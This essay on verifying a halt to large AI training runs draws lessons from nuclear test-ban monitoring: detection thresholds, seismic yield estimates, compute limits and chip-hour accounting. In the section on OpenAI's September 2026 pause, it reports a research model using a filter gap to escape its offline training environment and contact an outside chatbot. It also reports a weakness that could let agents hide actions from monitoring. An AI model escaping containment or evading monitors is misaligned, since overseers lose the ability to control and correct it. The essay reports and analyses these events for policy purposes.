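# Verifying that no large AI training run took place: what nuclear test-ban monitoring can teach

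## What can a monitor conclude from detecting nothing?

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Inspectors can check a limit on a stock of something, such as missiles, by counting. A ban on an activity is harder to check because inspectors need evidence that something did not happen. Monitors of nuclear testing have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and it has now come up again for artificial intelligence (AI). Several proposals would halt or slow the training of the largest AI models, and a government or company that stops training will want to know whether its rivals have stopped too.

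### The nuclear test ban

States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 barred its signatories from testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground testing legal. Every known test since 1980 has been underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises all read the ban as covering any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, however small.

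The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, runs the treaty's own monitoring network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), which will have 337 facilities when complete. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) reported that 307 of them were certified. The complete network will have 170 seismic stations, which record waves travelling through the ground, and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, half of which will also sample for radioactive xenon gas. Another 60 stations will detect infrasound, sound too low for humans to hear, and 11 will detect sound under water. The remaining 16 facilities are laboratories that analyse the air samples.

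After thirty years, the treaty is still not in force. It takes effect only once 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification. In February, the CTBTO counted 187 signatures and 178 ratifications. *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July, but Tonga is not one of the nine states still needed. Until the treaty is in force, the CTBTO can collect and share data but cannot send inspectors. The United States has accused China and Russia of very small tests, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing, which stopped in 1992.

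### What silence is worth

If the IMS runs for a year and records nothing that looks like a nuclear test, somebody may still have tested. The explosion may have been too small for the stations to detect, the tester may have muffled it, or an analyst may have mistaken it for an earthquake. No set of instruments can rule out every such case, so no monitor can prove that no violation occurred. A monitor can make the weaker claim that if a violation larger than X had occurred, the system would have detected it with probability P within time T.

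In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, asks the same three questions about any future limit on AI training: how large an undeclared training run must the monitors be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly? Daley writes that "we will not prove the negative" and instead sets the aim of catching significant cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

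The CTBTO's February statement is an incomplete claim of this kind. It concerned two very small seismic events that the network had recorded 12 seconds apart on 22 June 2020. The statement put the system's present limit at explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from its own data. The 500-tonne limit supplies X, but the statement gives no P or T, and a reader cannot work out how often the network would miss a 600-tonne test. The statement also shows a gap in the treaty, which bans chain reactions of any size although its network can reliably detect only the larger ones.

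How much a year without detections should change an observer's mind depends on P and on what the observer believed beforehand. Suppose the observer initially gave a violation probability q. Ignoring false alarms, that probability falls to q(1 − P) / (1 − qP) if the network reports nothing. An observer who starts at 10 percent ends up at about 1 percent if they believe the network catches 90 percent of violations, and at about 5 percent if they believe it catches only half. An observer who starts at 50 percent is still at about 9 percent even with the better network. Two governments can therefore both reason correctly from the same result and still disagree about how likely a violation is. How much remaining doubt each should accept is a political choice. For violations well below X, P is close to zero, so detecting nothing should leave an observer's estimate almost unchanged.

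The arithmetic also assumes that the instruments were working and that nobody had tampered with them, since a broken station detects nothing either. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the US government, describes how the CTBTO guards against these problems by authenticating and encrypting its data, fitting stations with intrusion detectors and keeping backups. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring effort. The detection figures also rest on an assumption about evasion. The Council's 2002 review gave a headline figure for what the finished network would detect and identify with high confidence, but that figure assumed that nobody was trying to hide a test.

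The time to detection, T, works differently for bombs and AI. A nuclear explosion is over in a fraction of a second, so a monitor can only detect it afterwards. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so an early alarm could still stop it. Daley writes that a system that detects the run only at the end "provides information, not a warning." An alarm that late is worth much less because the developer can copy the finished model.

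The number of violations matters too. A state that needs several tests to develop a weapon risks detection each time. If a network has an independent 50 percent chance of detecting each test, it will miss all of a series of five only about 3 percent of the time. An AI developer might need only one forbidden run, although it would have to keep that run hidden throughout.

### Four steps and two errors

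The National Research Council divides monitoring into four steps: detecting an event, locating it, identifying whether it was an explosion or a natural event such as an earthquake, and attributing it to whoever was responsible. The last step also includes estimating the explosion's size and determining whether it was nuclear, since mining companies also set off large chemical explosions.

The CTBTO detects and locates events and sends its member states a bulletin of them. It also offers a version that screens out events that look clearly like earthquakes. But the CTBT leaves it to the states to judge what an event was and who caused it. They can add evidence from their own satellites and seismometers, which arms controllers call national technical means. The Council rated the American ones above the IMS, but most of their data is secret, and a government that cannot show its evidence has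 to ask others to take its word. That is one reason a country with better instruments of its own still gains from a shared network.

A monitor can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging an innocent event as a possible violation. With a given set of instruments, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Analysts who flag anything slightly odd will miss few violations but raise many false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem than they first appear because innocent events far outnumber violations. Suppose, for illustration, that a network records 10,000 innocent events and one nuclear test in a year. If analysts wrongly flag just 1 percent of the innocent events, they will raise about 100 false alarms, and any single alarm will have roughly a one in a hundred chance of being real. An accusation on that basis would be reckless, so monitors need a way to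 follow up an alarm before anyone treats it as a finding. The test ban provides for on-site inspection for this purpose.

### What a large training run is

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer's chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for many batches. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the chips adjust the weights according to how well it did.

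Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible working rate for a data-centre chip of the mid-2020s, would complete about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Twenty thousand would need 50 days. The chips also need a great deal of electricity and cooling, and fast networking because they constantly exchange their adjustments. Daley calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event" for these reasons, and adds that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain.

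Yet a monitor can see a data centre without knowing what it is being used for, because the same cluster can serve customers, run permitted research or be used for military work. In the Council's terms, detection and location may be fairly easy for AI while identification is hard. Attribution could also be harder for AI than for bombs. Few parties could be responsible for an explosion under a state's own test site, whereas a company in one country can rent chips in another, or spread a run over several firms and jurisdictions.

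The CTBT also bans nuclear explosions of any size, whereas a halt to large training runs would leave smaller ones legal. X would then be set by the law as well as by what the instruments can detect. Even a perfect monitor would establish only that nobody had trained a model above the legal limit. Daley points out that developers can get new abilities out of an existing model without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer on each question.

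### Proposals for a halt in late 2026

No government has agreed to a halt, and most proposals ask for something milder. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September the heads of the companies were also discussing a slowdown. At a staff meeting, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Altman also backed a call to slow down from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. That call helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), so even a voluntary slowdown among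 competitors carries legal risk. In November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training, but opposed a general pause.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, goes much further with a draft international agreement that would forbid training above a fixed amount of computation. Such a rule would require monitors to show that no prohibited training had taken place.

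The White House has shown no interest in that. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information on the dangers of AI, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a promise to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The article mentions no limit on training.

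OpenAI has since supported government help with monitoring and coordination in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Its latest plan would have all labs show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed levels of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the plan does not specify the capability levels or how a lab would pass the check. A limit on capability would also be harder to monitor from outside than a limit on computation, because outsiders can see chips and power lines but not a model's abilities.

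### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

One company, OpenAI, temporarily stopped training its most capable models after an incident on 20 September 2026. A research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep its training environment offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI also suspended evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It resumed training on 1 October.

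Apparently, no one outside OpenAI could have checked the pause. Neither the news reports nor OpenAI's announcements mention an outside party that confirmed it, and every date comes from the company. The dates also conflict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has the pause starting on 20 September, while Condon's report for the Associated Press put the decision on 25 September, the day OpenAI announced it. The restart is stronger evidence, because training had been running again for three weeks when OpenAI disclosed it on 23 October (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Reuters did not mention any outsider noticing before then.

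Watching the data centres would probably not have helped much. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers stayed up throughout, so OpenAI's chips had plenty of other work. The announcement also did not define a breach. It referred to "most capable models" rather than a quantity of computation, so even an observer with full access to the chips would have had to ask OpenAI which runs counted. A delayed release is easier to verify, because anyone can check whether customers have the model. OpenAI announced such a delay on 28 September, when it held back a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

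Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had access to OpenAI's systems that year for a pilot review. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Their published findings concerned the company's safeguards, and Reuters did not report that they had any role in checking the pause. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

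## How small a nuclear explosion can be detected?

When test-ban monitors claim that no explosion larger than X took place, X is a yield, the energy that an explosion releases. Physicists state yield as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy, so one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. Published figures for the smallest underground test that monitors can detect range from 5 to 1,000 tonnes. Most of the spread comes from which stations a figure covers, where the test takes place, and how sure the monitors must be of what they have found.

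### How stations find an explosion

An underground explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock in all directions. This creates a P-wave, a pulse of compression in which the rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel. P-waves are the fastest seismic waves, so they arrive first. S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side, travel at about 60 percent of that speed, and surface waves spread along the ground. Analysts can tell explosions from earthquakes partly because explosions put more of their energy into P-waves and less into S-waves and surface waves.

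P-waves travelling through the deep Earth weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from the source. A network can therefore monitor a large country from outside its borders, and until the 1990s most monitoring worked this way. Detecting small explosions requires closer stations, which, within about 1,600 kilometres, also record waves that travel through the Earth's crust. These regional waves carry more information, but the crust varies so much from place to place that seismologists must first calibrate each region using events whose locations they already know.

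Western seismologists had documented most of the tests at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, using records from distant stations. After the Soviet Union broke up, they gained access to records from closer stations in Central Asia and found 26 more explosions, most of them below one kiloton, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

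A good station may record hundreds of signals a day, and a single signal gives little information about where it came from. Analysts and their software first look for signals at different stations that could share a source. A computer then starts with an assumed place, depth and time for the event, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the assumption until the calculated times fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. This normally takes three stations and produces an ellipse on the map that probably contains the source. Many IMS stations are arrays of 5 to 30 sensors spread over several square kilometres. The order in which a wave reaches the sensors gives its direction, and combining their records reveals signals too weak for a single sensor to detect.

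A monitoring network picks up some events at too few stations to locate them. The National Academy of Sciences reported that analysts at the prototype data centre that preceded the one in Vienna could not match 40 percent or more of a day's signals to any event, mostly because the source was too small to register at three stations. The National Research Council therefore defines a network's detection threshold as the smallest event that the network has a 90 percent chance of detecting at enough stations to locate it.

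### From magnitude to yield

Seismometers measure the movement of the ground, from which analysts have to work out the yield. They take the size of the P-wave at each station, correct it for distance and depth, and average the results to get the body-wave magnitude, mb. The scale is logarithmic: the waves from a magnitude 4 event are ten times as large as those from a magnitude 3 event. Past nuclear tests fit a formula of this form:

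mb = A + B log Y

The seismic magnitude of an explosion is A + B log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. A is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and it depends mainly on how well the local rock transmits P-waves. The National Research Council gives 4.45 for Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and for eastern Kazakhstan, but only 4.05 for Nevada, where the waves lose more energy. B is how quickly magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield. A value of 0.75 fits most past tests above about one kiloton, because testers buried larger devices deeper, and deeper explosions turn less of their energy into seismic waves. At a constant depth B is 1.0. The Council uses that value for events below magnitude 4, because a tester would probably not bury a very small device at the depth the 0.75 rule implies.

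For an event of magnitude 3.8 at Lop Nur, mb − A is −0.65. Rearranging the formula to Y = 10^((mb − A)/B) gives a yield of about 135 tonnes with B = 0.75 and about 220 tonnes with B = 1.0. If the same magnitude came from a region like Nevada, with A = 4.05 and B = 1.0, the yield would be about 560 tonnes. An analyst who had measured the magnitude perfectly could still be wrong about the yield by a factor of four. Better seismometers would not help, because the analyst needs to know the rock and the depth of burial, and a government that hides a test is unlikely to disclose either. The Council's use of B = 1.0 for small events is the more cautious choice, because it gives a larger estimate of the smallest detectable explosion.

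The material around the explosion can matter even more. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, the larger of two explosions on board registered at about magnitude 3.5. It took only a few tonnes to produce that signal, compared with about 100 tonnes in hard rock, because water passes on the energy far more efficiently. Deep, dry, loose sediment or a large underground cavity has the opposite effect and can make an explosion look ten times smaller than it is.

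### Why the published limits differ

The figures in the table all assume that nobody tries to muffle or disguise the explosion.

| Source | Limit | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | 1,000 tonnes | Detecting and identifying a test in any environment, with all methods combined |
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | 100 tonnes | Detecting an underground explosion in hard rock in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America and identifying it as an explosion, with the finished IMS |
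| National Research Council, 2012 | 200 tonnes | Detecting an underground test anywhere in the world, mostly from distant stations |
| National Research Council, 2012 | 20 tonnes | Detecting one in places of particular interest, with stations within 1,600 kilometres |
| National Research Council, 2012 | 5 tonnes | Detecting one at a test site that has its own monitoring instruments |
| CTBTO, 2026 | 500 tonnes | Identifying events consistent with a nuclear test, with the present IMS |

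The 2012 figures correspond to magnitudes 3.8, 2.8 and 2.2. Adding nearby stations lowers the detection limit from 200 tonnes to 20, though many of those stations do not belong to the IMS. Earthquake researchers run thousands of seismometers, and the United States has its own monitoring network. The 5-tonne figure refers to a possible future agreement between governments, separate from the CTBT. The National Research Council reported that cooperation between the United States and Norway had already lowered the limit to between 5 and 15 tonnes at Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic.

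Even for the IMS alone, the detection threshold varies with location and rock type. In late 2007, when 38 of its 50 primary seismic stations were sending data, it had a 90 percent chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.8 anywhere in the world and magnitude 3.4 across Asia, Europe and North Africa. In hard rock that transmits waves well, those magnitudes correspond to explosions of about 220 and 90 tonnes. In rock that transmits them poorly, as in Iran, they correspond to about 560 and 220 tonnes. The seismic stations are least sensitive in the southern oceans, but underwater microphones compensate there. The National Academy of Sciences put the detection limit for explosions in the sea at one tonne or less.

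Identifying an explosion usually takes a stronger signal than detecting it. For distant stations, the Academy's rough rule is that the signal must be half a magnitude unit stronger. With B = 1.0, that is a factor of about three in yield, so a network that detects an explosion of 200 tonnes could identify one of roughly 600 tonnes. With regional stations, this difference mostly disappears, because one nearby station may record the waves clearly enough to show that they came from an explosion. Monitors may still need radioactive traces or an inspection to show that the explosion was nuclear.

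The difference between detecting a test and identifying it probably explains much of the CTBTO's 500-tonne figure, though the organisation has described the figure inconsistently. On 6 February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) gave 500 tonnes as the level for "detecting" a test, and eleven days later as the level for "identifying" one. In a briefing, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) described it as the level at which the network could assess an event's cause with confidence. This second reading fits better, because the IMS recorded the two events of June 2020, which were far smaller. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said in April that the organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. Floyd (2026) was still using the figure in August.

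The network may also be less sensitive in practice than the 2012 figures suggest. In *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability*, Pennington and Price compared each station's detections with a global earthquake catalogue. They calculated how often each station missed an earthquake of a given size and distance, then combined the results to find the smallest event that three stations would detect with 90 percent probability. In most of the world, that was magnitude 4.0. With B = 1.0, this corresponds to about 350 tonnes where waves travel well and 890 tonnes where they travel poorly. They call their estimate conservative because published bulletins leave out many of the signals that analysts find.

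North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, came close to the stated limit. *The Capability for Seismic Monitoring of the North Korean Test Site* (Kvaerna, 2007) reports that the test registered at magnitude 4.1 and that several IMS stations detected it. With the constants for Lop Nur, that magnitude gives a yield of 340 to 450 tonnes.

The CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026) says that engineers originally designed the system to detect explosions of about one kiloton. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) says that one kiloton was never a formal design criterion, and that cost and the wish for even coverage largely shaped the network. According to Floyd, detecting explosions well below half a kiloton would take many more stations or much better data analysis. Analysts would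 also have more work, because they have to examine about 1.7 times as many natural events each time they halve the yield they are looking for. The 120 auxiliary seismic stations help to locate events that the primary stations have already found, but the data centre does not search their records for new ones. Doing so might be fairly cheap, and both the Academy and Pennington and Price expected it to improve detection.

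### Probability near the threshold

An explosion just under the threshold is still quite likely to be detected. The National Research Council calculated that the 2007 network in Asia, Europe and North Africa had a 90 percent chance of detecting a 90-tonne explosion in hard rock that transmits waves well, and a 10 percent chance of detecting a 35-tonne one. A government that wanted to be 90 percent sure of hiding even one test would therefore have to keep it to about 35 tonnes, well below the official threshold. The monitor can thus deter tests that it can't reliably detect.

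The threshold also changes from hour to hour. *Web Based Version of Threshold Monitoring for Near Real Time Estimation* (2023), a conference abstract, explains that the threshold rises when stations are noisy or out of service, or when a large earthquake drowns out smaller signals. The abstract describes a tool for tracking these changes, which the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR developed with the CTBTO's data centre. Kvaerna (1994) described the underlying method, which calculates the largest event that the network could have missed in any region at any moment. Ordinary detection software cannot provide this "negative evidence" because it lists only the events it has found.

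India's tests of May 1998 show how useful such an upper bound can be. India announced two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May, but seismic stations that had recorded its large test two days earlier detected nothing. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that any signal on the 13th must have been at most 1/500 the size of the one on the 11th. Any explosion that day was therefore very small or produced unusually weak seismic waves.

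### The 150-kiloton limit of 1974

In the earlier Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground tests below 150 kilotons. An explosion of that size produces waves about 50 times as large as those from a one-kiloton explosion, and stations all over the world record them. Monitors had no trouble detecting such tests or recognising them as explosions. The hard part was measuring their size accurately enough to tell a legal test of 140 kilotons from an illegal one of 160.

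Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to allow for one or two slight, unintended breaches of the treaty a year. Officials called this the "whoops" clause, according to van der Vink and Paine in *Science & Global Security*. The limit was also negotiable. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely breaches of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The magnitude formula shows how a legal test could lead to such a charge. A 150-kiloton test in eastern Kazakhstan would produce a magnitude of about 6.1, which an analyst using the Nevada value of A would read as about 510 kilotons, more than three times the limit. Experts disagreed about the remedy. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, concluded that distant seismometers could not measure yields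 accurately enough, and discussed CORRTEX, an American alternative that needed equipment at the test site. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the same decade, predicted that new talks between the two governments could make seismic estimates credible. The governments did cooperate closely, and the National Academy of Sciences credits that work with settling how magnitude relates to yield at each side's test sites.

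A ban on AI training above a fixed amount of computation would raise the same problem as the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, because monitors would have to measure runs close to the limit as well as find them.

### What a state could gain below the threshold

When President Clinton adopted a complete ban as the American negotiating position in 1995, he acknowledged that monitors could not reliably detect very small tests. According to the National Research Council's 1997 report, a tester can hide an explosion equivalent to a few pounds of TNT from standard detection methods. The exact American monitoring requirements are secret, but the report summarises them as the ability to detect "a few kilotons evasively tested" in selected areas.

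The National Academy of Sciences assessed how much undetected tests would matter by comparing three situations: no treaty, a treaty that every state keeps, and a treaty under which some states carry out only the tests they can hide. It then asked what a state could learn from tests of each size, and the National Research Council updated the answers in 2012. Explosions below one tonne would probably escape detection. An experienced nuclear state could use them to check that an accident would not set off a weapon, and a newcomer could gain some experience in weapons physics. Detection of explosions between one and 100 tonnes depends heavily on location, and an experienced state could use tests of this size to develop very small battlefield weapons. Monitors would probably detect a test between 100 tonnes and one kiloton unless the tester took steps to hide it. Such tests could allow an experienced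 state to prove compact weapons with yields up to one kiloton and a newcomer to improve its designs.

The largest military gains require larger explosions. The Council found that Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton before they could rely on a strategic weapon outside their past experience, and that any other state would need tests of that size to trust a modern hydrogen bomb. It expected American systems and a completed IMS to detect such tests even if the tester tried to hide them. On this reasoning, a detection threshold of a few hundred tonnes is low enough. The Academy concluded that successful cheating would not significantly change the Russian nuclear threat to the United States. It considered a world without the treaty more dangerous, because India and Pakistan could then more easily develop hydrogen bombs through testing, and other states might follow.

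A test ban cannot stop a state from building a simple nuclear weapon that needs no test. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested the design, and South Africa built six weapons of the same general type without a test. Floyd argued in April 2026 that any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test, Newsday reported, but these cases show that his claim is too strong for simple weapons. A state could also want only one test, for instance to check a design supplied by another country, and it would then avoid the rising chance of detection that comes with a long series.

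American opponents of the treaty also reject the main conclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports their view that other countries have many ways to evade detection and that secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. Small battlefield weapons are the hardest case for the treaty's supporters. The National Academy of Sciences noted that some members of Russia's nuclear establishment had publicly called for thousands of new ones, with yields of perhaps 10 to 100 tonnes. Tests in that range could escape the IMS. The National Research Council replied that Russia could almost certainly build such weapons from old designs without testing, and that the United States could respond without testing either. That reply relies on the record of more than 1,000 American tests. A country that borders Russia and has no nuclear weapons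 might reasonably want a lower detection threshold.

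## How large a training run would a halt have to rule out?

A ban on large training runs involves three limits that are easy to confuse. The run limit is the amount of computation, in FLOP, above which training is illegal. The cluster limit is the number of connected chips above which the owner must register them, so that inspectors know where to look. The detection limit is the smallest illegal run that monitors would catch with a stated probability. Negotiators can set the first two wherever they like, but the detection limit depends on the monitors' tools and access. The run limit and the detection limit can therefore be far apart, as the legal and detectable limits are under the CTBT.

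### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and get inspectors' approval. Smaller runs would need neither. Even when MIRI wrote the draft, this limit would have ruled out leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

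A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Because no treaty could recall those copies, the draft lets people keep using them and tries only to prevent large improvements.

The cluster limit is 16 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip rated at 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many, but three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the combined memory of 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the old definition had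 left an opening for training spread over many small sites. Owners must register a cluster that exceeds either limit, so those using chips with more memory than an H100 reach the memory limit with fewer chips.

MIRI chose the cluster limit to make illegal runs on unregistered chips impractically slow. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* observes that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that monitors might detect it. In practice training never reaches the rated speed, and at 40 percent of it the 10^24 FLOP run would take five years. This assumes that monitors can find clusters over the limit, but MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft, like the CTBT, would therefore forbid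 activity that its monitors could easily miss.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several governments already use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, but none bans training above its threshold. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). In California, for example, a developer that reaches the threshold must publish a report on the risks of each model it releases. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models.

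The European and state thresholds are still in force, but the American federal one is not. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also set a cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s, or some 6,000 times MIRI's figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Anthropic has proposed new federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also meet a financial test. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that this threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train the leading models, and that smaller firms would find the rules harder to afford (both reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). If Sacks's estimate is right, MIRI's run limit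 is about 1,000 times below the leading models of late 2026. Other treaty proposals set limits close to MIRI's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a limit of 10^24 FLOP from Trager and others and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI.

### From FLOP to chip-hours

Inspectors at a data centre can count chips and hours more easily than arithmetic operations. To compare what they find with a run limit, they need a conversion:

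chip-hours = FLOP / (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP, the legal threshold in California and New York, uses chips rated at 990 trillion operations a second with a utilisation of 40 percent. Each chip performs 396 trillion useful operations a second, so the run takes about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. Ten thousand chips would need about 290 days.

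The same assumptions give these figures for the other limits:

| Run size in FLOP | Where the figure comes from | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft: report the run and get approval | 7,000 | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 | MIRI's draft: ban on further training of older models | 70,000 | 7 hours |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft: ban on all training | 700,000 | 3 days |
| 10^25 | EU law and Anthropic's proposal | 7 million | 29 days |
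| 10^26 | California and New York | 70 million | 290 days |
| 10^27 | Leading models in late 2026, by Sacks's estimate | 700 million | 8 years |

The 40 percent figure is illustrative. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent in their cost estimates, which would cut the 10^26 run to 56 million chip-hours and about 230 days. The calculation also assumes that every chip runs continuously and performs 16-bit arithmetic. Newer chips are faster than the H100 and would need fewer hours.

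Utilisation creates a milder version of the problem that seismologists have with rock. An inspector who knows that a developer spent 70 million chip-hours on one run can't tell whether it used 10^26 FLOP, at 40 percent utilisation, or 1.25 × 10^26, at 50 percent. But the chips' rated speed caps the total at 2.5 × 10^26, and a cautious inspector can use that figure. Number formats could also cause disputes, because chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. The draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

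A low run limit also leaves monitors little time to catch a violation. A developer with 10,000 chips would need most of a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so an alarm after three months would still come in time to stop it. With the same chips, the developer would break MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days. A monitor who visits once a month would be too late, so the draft relies on continuous monitoring of every registered cluster.

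### How small a run could monitors detect?

The closest thing to a published detection limit for AI training is an error rate. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all the chip-hours they use, sort them by purpose, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. They argue that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat.

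Suppose the 6 percent error applies to all the chip-hours of a company with 100,000 H100s. The company has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the error comes to about 53 million. At 40 percent utilisation, that is enough for a run of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 75 times MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. To rule out a run at that limit from the accounts alone, the auditor would have to bring the error below 0.1 percent, and a larger company would need even more accurate accounts.

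Dean and Larsen have a different purpose, which is to show what share of its chips a company uses to make AI more capable during a slowdown. An error of 6 percent may be good enough for that. Monitors of a halt would combine such accounts with other evidence, but the calculation suggests that a run limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below what accounting alone could verify at a large company. Accounting could barely verify a limit of 10^26 FLOP at a company with 100,000 chips, and could not verify it at one with a million.

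### Why the same FLOP buys more each year

A 150-kiloton explosion releases as much energy today as it did in 1974, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model than it did a few years ago, because developers have found better model designs, training methods and data. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI adds that the decline looks much faster in more recent data.

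If a treaty aimed to hold capability constant and the threefold trend continued, it would have to divide its run limit by three each year. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years and to 10^22, the current monitoring threshold, after a little more than four. The cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two after two years. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would reach ordinary home computers within about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

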